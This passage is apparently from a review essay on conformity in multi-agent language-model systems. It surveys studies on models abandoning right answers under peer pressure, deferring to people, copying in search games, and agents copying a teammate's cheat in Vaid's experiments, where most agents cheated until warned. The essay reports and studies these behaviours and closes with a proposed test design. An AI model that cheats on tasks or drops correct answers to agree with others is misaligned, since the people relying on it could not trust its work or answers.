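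*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models were more likely to abandon a right answer when their peers agreed on a wrong one than to abandon a wrong answer when their peers agreed on the right one. Labels of authority also drew models towards an answer, whether or not it was correct. The paper advises developers to treat peers' answers as claims to check, and to give an agent extra weight only on evidence such as its past reliability. By that standard, DeepMind's expert bot merited extra weight in every training episode, but there was no such evidence for trusting the anti-expert.

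*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of a group misleading itself. Seven agents considered whether spiders approach people, and four began with the right answer. After three rounds of exchanging views, the group agreed on the wrong answer, and the first agent had gone from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one. This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often groups do this.

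More capable models may be better at resisting a misleading consensus. In one experiment described in *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's study, each agent in a group had private evidence for the right choice, while the information they all shared pointed to a wrong one. The agents had to speak up against the consensus to succeed, and performance seemed to rise with the models' intelligence.

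### When the wrong partners are human

Much less of this evidence concerns people. Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier work in which models deferred to human users even when the models' own answers were right. They also cite a study that reduced this tendency with targeted training data.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 openly available models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers, and changed only how the peers were described. With no description, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the peers were described as "human participants", the rate was 11.8%, which was not significantly different. It was 17.4% when they were described as "AI assistants" like the model, and 4.2% when they were described as members of a differently coloured group, a label with no meaning.

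The models therefore discounted some outsiders but not people. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded deference to humans so heavily that it overrides the usual distrust of outsiders. They also note that the models may have already assumed that unlabelled participants were human, in which case the label added nothing. No people took part in the study, and the participants labelled as human, like MEDAL-ADR's human partner, could not respond to anything the model did.

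Asking the models to reason before answering cut the undescribed group's influence from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most effects of group labels shrank and were no longer significant.

### Where the mechanism may differ

In MEDAL-ADR's training, every partner knew the order, so the agent may never have learned that a partner could be wrong. That can't explain why a language model follows a misleading partner, because its training text is full of people who make mistakes, lie, argue and correct each other. Hussain and Nielbo found that their models even discounted overconfidence a little, since peers who claimed to be certain persuaded them less than peers who simply stated an answer.

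Language models can follow a misleading partner for other reasons. Developers train them to produce answers that people prefer, which can teach them to agree, while MEDAL-ADR got no reward for pleasing anyone. Language models also pick up patterns from examples in their input. Shah and colleagues gave a language model called Gopher ten worked examples of simple sums, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher could do the sum, but it continued the pattern in the examples.

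A person can also warn a language model in words. In one of Vaid's experiments, where the record carried no labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one. MEDAL-ADR has no input for warnings about its partner.

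The conformity tests also leave out the sphere agent's most striking behaviour, which was to keep following while its score fell. In most of them, a model sees its peers' answers, replies once, and never learns how the reply affected its score. A search game in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Over 15 rounds, players guessed locations, received payoffs and could see other players' guesses. Agents using a standard language model copied others 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The agents' copying was only weakly correlated with their payoffs (0.25), and the researchers describe it as imitation of positions more than learning from payoffs.

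In that game, agents that used standard statistical search methods copied about 75% of the time and still performed better than the language-model agents, so frequent copying was not in itself the problem.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) also gives a reason not to blame every social failure on following bad partners. The researchers adapted Rendell and colleagues' tournament, with ten agents choosing among 25 options for 100 rounds. A simple program earned more by observing its peers, but the language-model agents did not benefit, and copying poor options was not the cause.

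A developer could reproduce the anti-expert test with a language model by giving the model a partner that is wrong in every round, showing it the penalty after each choice, and counting the rounds until it stops following the partner. The developer could then repeat the test with the partner described as a person, and again with a real person who has been told to give wrong advice. The model should also face a partner that is usually right, because a model that ignored everyone would pass the other versions.
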